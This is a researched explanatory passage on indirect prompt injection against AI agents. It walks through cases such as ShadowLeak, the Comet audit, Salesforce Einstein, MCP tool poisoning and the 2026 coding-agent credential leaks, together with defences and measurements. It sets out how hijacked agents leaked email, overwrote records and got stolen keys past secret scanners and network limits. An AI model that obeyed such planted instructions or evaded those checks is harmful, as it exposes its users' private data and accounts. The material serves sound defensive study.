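An injection meant to steal data also needs a way to send the data out. As the Superhuman AI and EchoLeak cases showed, an app that automatically loads images can provide one even if the assistant can't send messages. Links and previews can do the same.

All three work because a program that opens a web address sends the whole address, including any private data in it, to the server that hosts the page. Servers commonly log these requests, and the attacker can read the log. OpenAI describes this risk in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

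A link usually triggers a web request only when someone clicks it, as in the Slack AI demonstration, but an image usually triggers one without a click. A preview, the small summary that many chat services show below a link, doesn't need a click either, because software fetches the page to create it.

Willison (2023) reported in April 2023 that Roman Samoilenko had found a way to take chat data from ChatGPT through an image. Willison later added that OpenAI had begun to address the problem in December 2023. By June 2024, Willison (2024) had listed the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot Chat and in products from Google, Amazon and Writer.

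GitHub responded by blocking images from untrusted sites. Amazon's business assistant, Q, had a similar leak, and according to *Trust No AI* (2024) Amazon fixed it by no longer turning addresses into links. Microsoft calls this type of protection *deterministic* because it blocks a particular route for leaking data whatever the model does. A trained detector only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

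A list of trusted sites can fail, as it did in EchoLeak. OpenAI explains that many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. It adds that a very strict list produces frequent warnings, which can teach people to click through without thinking.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address. It keeps an index of public addresses, which a separate program collects from the web without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can automatically load an address in the index, because that address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another site or shows the user a warning before opening it. OpenAI says this protects only against quiet leaks through the address itself and doesn't make the page trustworthy. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration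 Mitigations in New Paper* finds that the check makes attacks more complex but leaves some ways around it.

Restricting what the chat window displays doesn't help if the agent can make web requests itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. The attacker hid text in an email instructing the agent to find private data in the inbox and include it in a web request. The request came from the service's servers, so the inbox owner's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not record it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

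### Giving the model only what a person can see

Gibney's first recommendation is to extract the text that the reader sees and pass only that to the model. Li built Prism, a tool that does this for office files. It follows the rules of the file format to work out which text is visible and how each number should appear. Where the position of the text matters, it renders the page with two different programs and compares the results.

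Li tested Prism on 28 further files that used four of the five attacks. Three models were misled in all 84 answers when given an ordinary extract, but in none when given Prism's version. Checking the format rules takes about half a millisecond per file, but rendering, which nearly every presentation needs, takes about 12 seconds. Text that is technically visible but too small to read remains a weakness.

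This approach also removes useful material. Image descriptions don't appear on the page, but blind people rely on them because screen readers read them aloud. Someone who asks an assistant to turn speaker notes into a script, or to check a spreadsheet's hidden rows, needs the text that the tool removes. In PDFs, some of the information that attackers can misuse helps software recover text from unusual fonts. Graves warns that deleting all invisible characters can break emoji and the scripts of several Indian languages.

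Prism can also report the differences and leave the file intact, which is less drastic. Someone then has to decide what to do about each warning, and Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%).

A copy of exactly what a person sees can still contain a visible instruction. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) found in *Render Before Reading* that converting untrusted text into an image before the model reads it weakens such instructions. Unlike a screenshot of the page, the image shows all the text the method receives, so an instruction hidden in the original would become visible. They argue that the method works because developers mostly train models to follow instructions given as text.

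The study tested an agent doing banking tasks against attacks from two automated methods and from seven experts, who spent 144 hours on theirs. At least one attack succeeded in 97.6% of scenarios against Claude Haiku 4.5 when the content arrived as text, but in only 9.5% when it arrived as an image. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rate barely changed, from 100% to 97.8%. The images also made precise work harder, and two of three models solved 9 to 10 percentage points fewer programming problems, where one misread character can ruin a correction. Converting text to images offers no protection against attacks that already arrive as images, such as the one Chen and colleagues used.

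How much protection images give also depends on what the attacker wants. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in documents and gave six models each document as text and as page images. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, followed an instruction to add a marker to its answer 73.8% of the time with text and 5.0% with images. But it followed an instruction to replace its whole answer 98.7% of the time with text and 78.0% with images. In a further test, the attacker could try up to eight wordings, and the gap between text and images for adding a marker shrank from 37 percentage points to 3.

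The models could often read the instructions they didn't follow, so the protection seems to come from their training. Developers could therefore weaken it by accident. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models to follow harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

Making hidden text visible gives people a chance to catch an attack. If the hidden passage in Gibney's second email had been visible, the model might have written the same false summary, but anyone who opened the email would have seen two different amounts. People may still miss the discrepancy, because they use a summariser to avoid opening every email.

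## Browsers and web pages

Like an email, a web page has a source, a display and an extract. But an attacker can put text into this channel without knowing anyone's address, by publishing a page or posting a comment. The attacker then has to wait for an agent to visit, or draw it in with a search result or a link. A *browser agent*, a model that operates a web browser for its owner, may read the attacker's text while signed in to the owner's email and bank accounts.

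### What a browser agent reads and does

Suppose the woman with the inbox asks an assistant to find her a hotel. A simple search tool sends a query, fetches the text of a few pages and passes it to the model. The requests typically come from the developer's servers without a login, so the tool receives only what the sites show to any visitor. An injected instruction could bias the recommendation, and it might also leak part of the conversation if the tool opens an address that the instruction supplies. But the tool can't open her mailbox or pay for a room.

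A browser agent receives more of each page, in a form that depends on the product. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, compare four forms, which they call views:

- **HTML**, including comments and hidden passages
- **Markdown**, the text with simple marks for headings and links
- **the accessibility tree**, a structured list of the text, buttons and fields, which browsers build for screen readers
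- **a screenshot**, which shows roughly what a person would see

The agent may also be able to read local files, the browsing history and pages open in other tabs. It can click, type and submit forms, and The Hacker News' *New BioShocking Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Leaking User Credentials* (2026) points out that it can do this on sites where the user is already signed in. Those sites recognise her by a *cookie*, a small piece of data that her browser sends with every request. When the agent uses her browser, its requests carry her cookies, so her bank, for example, can't easily tell whether she or the agent made them.

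### How an agent weakens the separation between websites

The *same-origin policy* lets people safely keep a bank's website and an unfamiliar one open in the same browser. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port, which usually means one website. The policy generally stops a script from one origin from reading another origin's data, so a hostile page can't read the bank balance shown in the next tab.

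A browser agent can carry data between a hotel page and a mailbox without breaking the browser's rules for keeping sites separate. It reads the hotel page, then the mailbox, and both texts end up in the same context. It can then type something from the mailbox into a form on the hotel page. The browser allows every step because people do the same thing when they copy a booking number from an email.

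The security company Trail of Bits tested several agentic browsers and published the results in January 2026 as *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It divides the system into four zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones, and an attacker can do more harm by combining those movements.

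| What the injection makes the agent do | What Trail of Bits achieved |
|---|---|
| Accept outside text into the chat | The agent repeated false information as fact |
| Also send a request to an outside server | The agent leaked details from the chat |
| Also read a site where the user is signed in | The agent leaked private data from that site |
| Accept outside text, then change the browser's state | The agent signed the user in to the attacker's account, or added pages to the browsing history |

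A user who has been signed in to the wrong account might enter private information there, believing the account to be their own.

Trail of Bits compares the leak from a signed-in site to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site with the visitor's cookies attached. The comparison slightly understates the problem, because the same-origin policy normally prevents the hostile page from reading the other site's reply, whereas an agent reads the reply as part of its task and can pass it on.

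Restricting which sites the agent could contact did not reliably stop leaks, because the researchers found side channels through sites that the browsers allowed. In another test, they sent an Instagram user a direct message containing an injection. When the user asked the agent to summarize the page or the latest message, it retrieved and leaked contact names or parts of other messages. The attacker's text and the private data came from the same origin, so separating websites would not have kept them apart. The same applies to any site that shows users text written by other people, including Reddit, LinkedIn and Wikipedia.

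Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, and it gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the attacks worked or whether the companies have fixed the flaws. The study does show that these attacks were possible in real browsers, and its explanation applies to any agent that shares its owner's logins.

### The Comet audit

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits to test its browser, Comet, before launch. The testing took place in April 2025, and the company published its account in February 2026. Comet's assistant sits in a sidebar, where it can read the current page and the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would.

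Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* starts with a threat model, a map of what an attacker might want and how they could reach it. Its two main zones are the user's computer, which holds the browser profile, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hold the chat and agent sessions. The testers then looked for tools that move data between the two, such as those that fetch pages, control the browser and search browsing history.

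The testers built five working exploits. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant instead collected the user's email from Gmail and sent it to the attacker's server. Between them, the exploits used false directions for writing the summary, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake messages from the user. The last two imitate a more trusted role, so they are examples of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. One exploit stopped working after the testers made a trivial correction to its wording, which suggests that the assistant's ability to recognise an attack was fragile.

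Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits quotes him but does not describe a retest. It recommends that developers map these risks from the start, keep outside content separate from instructions, test with realistic attacks, check AI input as they would any other untrusted input, and give an agent only the permissions it needs.

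Closing those gaps did not make Comet immune to injection. In June 2026 The Hacker News reported that the security firm LayerX had used a different deception, in which the agent acted as if it were playing a game, to make six AI browsers and assistants copy a user's credentials and send them to an attacker. The six included Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's browser extension. According to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, LayerX reported the attack to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, and their responses were uneven.

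### Extending the same-origin policy to agents

For the long term, Trail of Bits proposes applying the same-origin policy to the agent's chat. The software would keep a list O of every origin whose content has entered the chat, and use its length to decide what the agent can request:

- if |O| = 0, the agent can send a request anywhere
- if |O| = 1, it can send requests only to that origin
- if |O| ≥ 2, it can send none, because the software can't tell which origin influenced the model

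Each attached file would count as a separate origin, and a web search would count as several. This rule would have blocked the leaks in the Comet audit, because the assistant could not have sent anything to anyone once it held text from both the attacker's page and Gmail.

The rule would also block much of what people want from a browser agent. If the woman's agent read two hotels' websites to compare them, it could no longer book a room at either. She could start a new chat and give it only the hotel she chose, but then she would be doing part of the agent's job. And the rule would not reliably stop the Instagram attack, because an agent that had read only Instagram could still send private data to the attacker in an Instagram message. It is simpler to have the agent browse while logged out, but then it can't do tasks that need an account.

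### How common injections are on the public web

These tests show what an attacker could do, but not how often an agent will come across an attack. Two studies looked for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each for well-known injection phrases. Google then used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles and research papers that discussed prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of malicious instructions to steal data or delete files.

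Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but doesn't say how many injections it found. Without a count, the increase is hard to interpret, because a rise from 50 cases to 66 would also be 32%.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The true figures are probably higher, because a phrase search misses injections with unfamiliar wording and many in other languages.

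Site operators placed 81% of these injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that others supplied, such as job adverts, and only 2% were in comments and other user posts. A careful owner would find this last kind hardest to avoid, because a stranger adds the injection to an otherwise trustworthy site. These posts were rare, but they were spread over 81 hosts, so they were not confined to a few badly run forums.

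To study the injections' aims, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more found through two search engines for internet-connected servers. Because these came from a targeted search, they cannot be used to estimate how common injections are. Some injections had more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
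| Prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Redirect the model for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of this text is aimed at programs that collect web pages in bulk, and much of it looks like a protest or a defence by site owners who don't want AI companies to take their content. It is also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. About 70% of the injections were in places a browser never displays, and more than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An agent that works from the page's text or a screenshot would not normally receive those headers.

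### Whether injections found on the web work

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 attempts.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Produced no usable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
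| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text probably did worst because, as with PDFs, extraction can discard the signs that a passage was hidden, while the other formats preserved some of them. Khodayari and colleagues warn that the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some runs failed when these long inputs exceeded the models' limits. But excluding those runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so they don't fully explain the gap.

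The smallest models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text. The two closed-source models followed 0.6% across all formats. In six cases, a model identified an injection and followed it anyway. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an injection would make a browser agent click or send something.

These figures suggest that the average page poses little danger. An agent that read 100 random pages from the archive each day would have about a 25% chance of encountering at least one injection in a year. If it followed 3.9% of the injections it encountered, its chance of obeying one that year would be about 1%, and the instruction would most likely be nonsensical. Popular websites had lower injection rates, so the risk in everyday browsing could be even smaller.

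One page can be enough, however, if an attacker can get the right person's agent to open it instead of waiting for a chance visit. The surveys were also more likely to catch crude attempts than careful ones, because both searched for familiar phrases. Common Crawl omits most social media and anything behind a login, and a site can show a harmless page to an archive's crawler and a hostile one to an AI agent.

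Attackers may also have had little reason to develop more sophisticated attacks. Google suggests that they consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that until recently even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious task reliably. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable. The number of pranks on the web is therefore a poor guide to what an agent would face from someone who wanted access to a particular company's accounts.

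### BrowseSafe++: injections that a browser agent met

*BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Perplexity and two universities, uses data closer to what browser agents encounter. The researchers started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, including shared documents, web apps and email. They used a classifier and a set of text patterns to pick out suspicious pages. Three models then voted twice each on whether a page contained a working injection, and the researchers kept pages with at least four of the six votes.

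The researchers replaced private details on each page, left the injection unchanged, and made a second copy without the injection. Together with older material, this produced 38,675 pairs of pages. The pairing prevents a detector from scoring well just by learning that hostile pages tend to cover certain topics.

These injections look more dangerous than those in the public archive. Chen and colleagues labelled 6,887 of the 38,675 as attempts to extract data, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found only 13. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since some of the older material was artificial and the labels record what an injection asks for, not who wrote it. Some of the injections could be tests by security researchers. *BrowseSafe++* doesn't give the total number of pages the agent read, so it can't show how often an agent encounters an injection.

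Chen and colleagues tested detectors on 18,350 pages, half of which contained an injection. The table gives the share of pages each detector classified correctly, then the share of clean pages it wrongly flagged. The researchers trained one of the detectors, the small BrowseSafe-Guard, on other pairs from the same collection.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
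| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1% | 93% / 7% | 93% / 6% | 93% / 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91% / 14% | 91% / 15% | 91% / 14% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88% / 4% | 87% / 4% | 86% / 5% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% / 25% | 89% / 21% | 86% / 28% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76% / 46% | 77% / 33% | 82% / 26% | 78% / 28% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 73% / 48% | 72% / 29% | 75% / 39% | 59% / 7% |

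The view affected some detectors much more than others. GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on all three text views, while GPT-5.4 nano missed roughly three-quarters of the injections in screenshots. The view also affected which attacks the models caught. With Markdown, detection fell by about 4 percentage points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for attempts to give the model a new role or preferences. Checking several views can catch more attacks, though it would also add false alarms. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single view and 88% when a warning in any of the three text views counted.

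*BrowseSafe++* gives only page counts, not detection scores, for each website type and language. News sites and blogs account for 31% of the pairs, shared documents for 17%, forums for 14% and checkout pages for less than 1%. In 24% of pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. A detector might learn to treat that mismatch as a warning sign and then do worse on attacks in the page's own language, but *BrowseSafe++* doesn't test for this.

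BrowseSafe-Guard's lead may also be partly due to how the researchers built the collection. The test pages came from the same source as the training pages, and the collection could not include attacks that both the original classifier and the text patterns missed. As with the PDF detector, false alarms would be a nuisance in ordinary use. A stricter threshold lowered the false-alarm rate on HTML from 1.35% to 0.83%, but if one page in 124,000 contained an injection, the detector would still wrongly flag about 1,000 clean pages for every page with an injection.

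### Detecting an injection and resisting it

A model that can identify an injection may still obey it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models a task on each attacked page and separately asked them whether the page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection when asked separately. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 16% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. A model counted as following an injection even if it only adopted a tone that the injection alone had asked for. The models were also instructed to finish without pausing for confirmation, so a product that asks its user before acting might do better.

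The researchers then let an automated attacker revise the injections, with up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. An attack counted as successful if any attempt reached its goal. The original injections had succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the model. After revision, they succeeded on 31% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five models. This is the clearest evidence that injections found in the wild are weak because little effort went into them.

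The attacker's success also depended on the goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker achieved 41% of goals that required the agent only to give a particular answer, but 8% of those that required it to make a change, such as sending a message or editing a file. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. A browser agent that mostly reads and reports may therefore fail more often than one that acts, but usually with less serious results.

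Placing BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reduced the attacker's success rate from 94% of tasks to 84%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 98% to 91%. Users could easily miss the attacks that succeeded, because in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also completed the user's task.

### Browser extensions

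An attacker can also reach a browser agent through a browser extension. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that extensions can read and change web pages, intercept network requests and access cookies. Ad blockers and password managers need similar permissions, so these don't necessarily look suspicious.

In September 2026 Forever Security published BragJack, a demonstration that one extension could hijack the AI features of five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each assistant takes commands from a web page run by its developer. The extension tampered with that page, so its commands appeared to come from the developer. This attacker doesn't have to deceive the model with text on a website, so training the model to distrust web pages won't help.

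In Chrome, the researchers could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone. In Comet, they could read files and control the agent. In Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, they could control the agent but not read local files. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings for the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account. The attacks were demonstrations and worked only if the victim had already installed the attacker's extension.

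A July 2026 report by Manifold Security described a narrower flaw in Claude for Chrome. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the product would start any of nine built-in tasks on a click without checking that the user had made it. Another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Constantin writes that any extension could do this, but The Hacker News reports that the extension needed permission to run code on Claude's website.

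Anthropic had already limited outside requests to the fixed list of tasks in May, after an earlier flaw. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports that Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's findings and closed them as resolved. The researchers disagreed, because the change had limited which tasks other extensions could request but not which extensions could request them. They said the bypass still worked in the version current in July. Manifold rated the flaw high severity under the default setting, which required the user to approve the task first, and critical for users who had chosen to let Claude act without asking. The approval box offered limited protection, since the request could look like an ordinary task from Claude, with no obvious sign that another extension had started it.

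## API integrations, connectors and code repositories

A model can also receive outside text from other programs, without a browser or mailbox. An *API* (application programming interface) lets one program request data or actions from another. People use "API integration" for at least four arrangements, which differ greatly in how much they expose the model to injected instructions.

Suppose a shop uses a model in four ways. One program sends it each complaint with a fixed request to label the complaint "refund", "repair" or "other". A help page uses it to search a set of documents and answer customers' questions. A staff assistant looks up and edits customer records through *connectors*, which are ready-made links to other services. A coding agent fixes bugs in the shop's website.

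| Arrangement | Who can write the text the model reads | What the model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed request | The developer, and anyone whose words the program inserts into the request | Its answer, and whatever the program does with that answer |
| Document search | Anyone who can add or edit a document in the store | Its answer, including any links and images |
| Connectors to business services | Anyone who can get text into a connected service, for example through a form or ticket | Any record or message that the connectors' permissions cover |
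| Coding agent | Anyone who contributes to the code or its libraries, and in a public repository usually anyone with an account | Files, and anything else that its commands and credentials can reach |

The labelling program is fairly safe if it accepts only the three labels, because an injection in a complaint can then only cause a wrong label. But if the shop pays out automatically whenever the label is "refund", a fraudster can get money by injecting an instruction to choose that label. In the document search, as in a mailbox search, an injection works only if a question retrieves it. Outsiders can plant one much more easily in a collection that includes customer reviews than in one that holds only the shop's own manuals.

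A coding agent may have different limits on reading and writing. Anthropic's *How we approach security* explains that Claude Code can read files outside the folder where the developer started it, but needs the developer's permission to write there. This protects the developer's other files better from damage than from theft, since stealing a file requires only that the agent read it and send its contents out.

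### Records that outsiders can fill in

A customer record has named fields, and the database can require a date in one and a number in another. Tight restrictions help, because a field that accepts only five fixed values can't carry an injected instruction. But a subject or comment field accepts any text, and a model can still treat that text as an instruction despite the labels and brackets around it. If outsiders can fill in that field, the record is no safer than an email.

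Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated this in 2025 on Einstein, the AI assistant in Salesforce's customer-record software. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* explains that companies often let customers open a support case by email or web form, and many of these forms require no login. A stranger can therefore add text to the company's records without breaking in.

As an unusual precaution, Salesforce had Einstein put the records it looked up straight on the screen without having the model process them. This made the assistant less useful but should have stopped injections. However, the results stayed in the conversation's context, so the model processed them as soon as the employee asked a follow-up question. The lookup returned only each case's subject line, which could hold 255 characters, so the researchers got around the limit by spreading their instructions over four cases.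 The screen showed only the first three results, but the model received all of them.

An employee could trigger the attack just by asking Einstein for the open cases and then asking what the first one was about. Einstein then overwrote the contact details of the company's customers. The Decoder reports that in the version Zenity showed at the Black Hat security conference, the new email addresses led to a domain the attacker controlled. Each new address encoded the original one, so the attacker could tell who a message was meant for.

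The attack required Einstein to have permission to update contacts, which it doesn't have by default. An administrator has to add that action, although Zenity Labs says this takes two clicks. Zenity Labs wrote that the attack still worked and that Salesforce had given no date for a fix, but Salesforce said it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025. Zenity Labs may have written its account before then.

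Salesforce soon had to fix another leak, in Agentforce, its platform for building agents. As in EchoLeak, the data left through an image. Salesforce let the app load images only from listed sites, but one domain on the list had expired. Willison describes how researchers registered that domain and received sales-lead data on their own server. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agents from producing links to untrusted addresses. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the company learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and deployed the new protection on 8 September.

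Connectors can give an agent access to far more of a database than its job requires. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that Zenity built a copy of a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, connected it to a test Salesforce account and used an injection to make it return complete customer records. Microsoft confirmed that this particular injection no longer works.

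Outsiders can even add text to records that aren't meant to take their input. A web firewall may log blocked requests verbatim, so an attacker can put text in the log by sending a request that the firewall blocks as intended. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) describes an attack in which a coding agent later reviews such a log and follows the attacker's instructions, with a reported success rate of 90% against Claude Code.

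### The Model Context Protocol

Zenity also showed that a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, could make the coding tool Cursor run code and reveal passwords or API keys from a developer's files if the developer had connected Cursor to Jira. The connection used the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 so that developers would not have to build a separate connector for every pairing of model and service.

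Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *MCPTox* how the Model Context Protocol (MCP) works. The application that runs the model, called the host, connects to one or more MCP servers, each of which offers tools such as "read file" or "send email". Each server sends the host its tools' names and plain-language descriptions, which the host puts into the model's context. When the user asks for something, the model uses the descriptions to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. The server runs the tool and returns the output, which also enters the context.

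A server therefore supplies text both before the user has asked for anything and after a tool has run, and either text can contain an injection. The injection in the Jira ticket arrived as tool output, and its author needed access only to the ticket. Only whoever controls the server can supply a hostile tool description, but that description can affect every task while the server remains connected.

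Putting an injection in a tool's description is called *tool poisoning*. Suppose a user connects a trusted server that handles files and an unfamiliar one that supposedly offers a security check. The description of the security check can include a false rule that makes the model read a private key whenever the user asks for a new file. The model reads the key with the trusted file tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so restricting its permissions would not prevent the attack.

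Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,348 cases based on 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. In each case, they added one poisoned tool to the list, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the attacker's goal. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. The highest rates were 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 70.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4. All the models are now old.

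These rates assume that the user has already connected a hostile server, which is a large part of the attacker's work. They also count only valid answers, and a real host might have asked the user before making some of the calls. But the test counted an attack as failed if the model was fooled but called the poisoned tool itself, so the rates miss some cases of manipulation. Hardly any attacks failed because a model detected the danger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases.

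Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are often easier to poison because they follow instructions better. That may hold within some model families, but o1-mini, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which had three of the highest rates, were all small models for their time. The high rates may also result from the test set-up, which put third-party tool descriptions in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers train models to trust most.

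The channel also affected which attacks worked. When the researchers took injections that earlier benchmarks had placed in tool output and moved them into tool descriptions, almost none succeeded. Those injections contained a command but didn't specify when to carry it out, and a model processes tool descriptions before it has a task to divert. A model can therefore do very well on a test of injections in tool output but still do badly when they are in descriptions.

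A server can benefit from the model's reliance on tool descriptions without including any instructions. *MCPXKIT* (2025) found that a tool that described itself as the best option attracted use more than 70% of the time. A filter for suspicious commands would not catch such a description, since it resembles ordinary advertising.

The host application can greatly affect whether an injection succeeds. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested four kinds of tool poisoning on seven hosts, and the success rate ranged from 0% in Claude Desktop to 100% in Cursor. Four kinds of attack are too few to rank the products reliably. But all seven use the same protocol, so the protocol alone can't explain the range.

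### Coding agents that read issues and comments

A code repository holds a project's files and their history. On GitHub, the largest repository host, anyone with an account can usually open an *issue* in a public project to report a bug, comment on it, or propose a change to the code in a *pull request*. Maintainers decide whether to accept the change, but an agent may process the text of an issue, comment or pull request before they have seen it.

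Many projects run agents through GitHub Actions, a service that starts automatic jobs, called workflows, when something happens in the repository. Each job runs on a temporary machine called a runner, which may hold API keys and a GitHub token, a short-lived password with whatever permissions the workflow requests. A traditional workflow runs commands that the maintainers chose in advance, while an agent that sorts issues or reviews pull requests chooses its commands after processing a stranger's text.

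An attacker may not even have to wait, because opening an issue can both deliver the text and start the agent.

Microsoft (2026) observed attackers attempting injection in public repositories that used agents from several companies. In one, an issue posing as a feature request got a bot to add hidden malicious code to a documentation page and propose the change in a pull request. If a maintainer had accepted it, the code could have stolen visitors' login sessions. The repository was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

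### The coding-agent flaws of 2026

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed flaws in three widely used agents. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account. Microsoft then reported a flaw in Claude Code Action, a more general Anthropic product. Lisichkin's *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026) describes another, which the security company Pillar found in a workflow Google used to sort new issues.

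| Agent | Where the injection was | What it could expose | The developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue, and comments | Gemini API key | Added instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | Called it a known limitation and began exploring further restrictions |
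| Claude Code Action | Issues, pull requests or comments | Anthropic API key and possibly others | Stopped the file-reading tool from opening certain system files |
| Google's issue-sorting workflow | Text of an issue | Gemini API key and a GitHub token | Disabled the workflow, then enforced limits on commands |

Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code for security problems. Guan found that it copied the pull request's title into the model's prompt, placed no limits on the tools the model could use, and gave the model's commands access to all the runner's credentials. The sample workflow in Anthropic's *claude-code-security-review* lets the agent read the repository and comment on pull requests. With those settings, an attacker could not use a stolen GitHub token to change the code, but could use a stolen API key to run Claude at the owner's expense.

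Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. The company said it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection. Its documentation now advises using the tool only on trusted pull requests, and recommends that a maintainer approve each outsider's contribution before workflows run. OpenClaw's developers take a similar position, assuming a single trusted operator. Limiting use to trusted pull requests is awkward for a security review tool, however, because code from strangers most needs review.

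Fewer repositories were at risk than the rating suggests. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a *fork*, an outsider's copy of the repository. A project became vulnerable to outsiders' pull requests only if its maintainers had chosen a setting that supplied the secrets anyway. Workflows triggered by issues and comments don't have this protection.

The Copilot agent had more defences than the other two products in Guan's disclosure. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the agent's commands, scanned its changes for secrets and restricted which sites it could contact. Guan got past all three. The agent found the credentials in other processes on the same machine, disguised them to avoid the patterns the scanner looked for, and sent them out in a pull request on GitHub, a site the network rules had to allow. The attack needed a person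 to assign the issue to Copilot, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, but that person would have seen only a harmless request.

In *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (June 2026), GitHub announced that it would extend its checks on code written by Copilot to code written by other companies' agents. The checks look for vulnerable code, unsafe libraries and exposed secrets. They may catch the results of an injection, but they don't prevent an agent from following injected instructions, and Guan had already got stolen credentials past the secret scanner.

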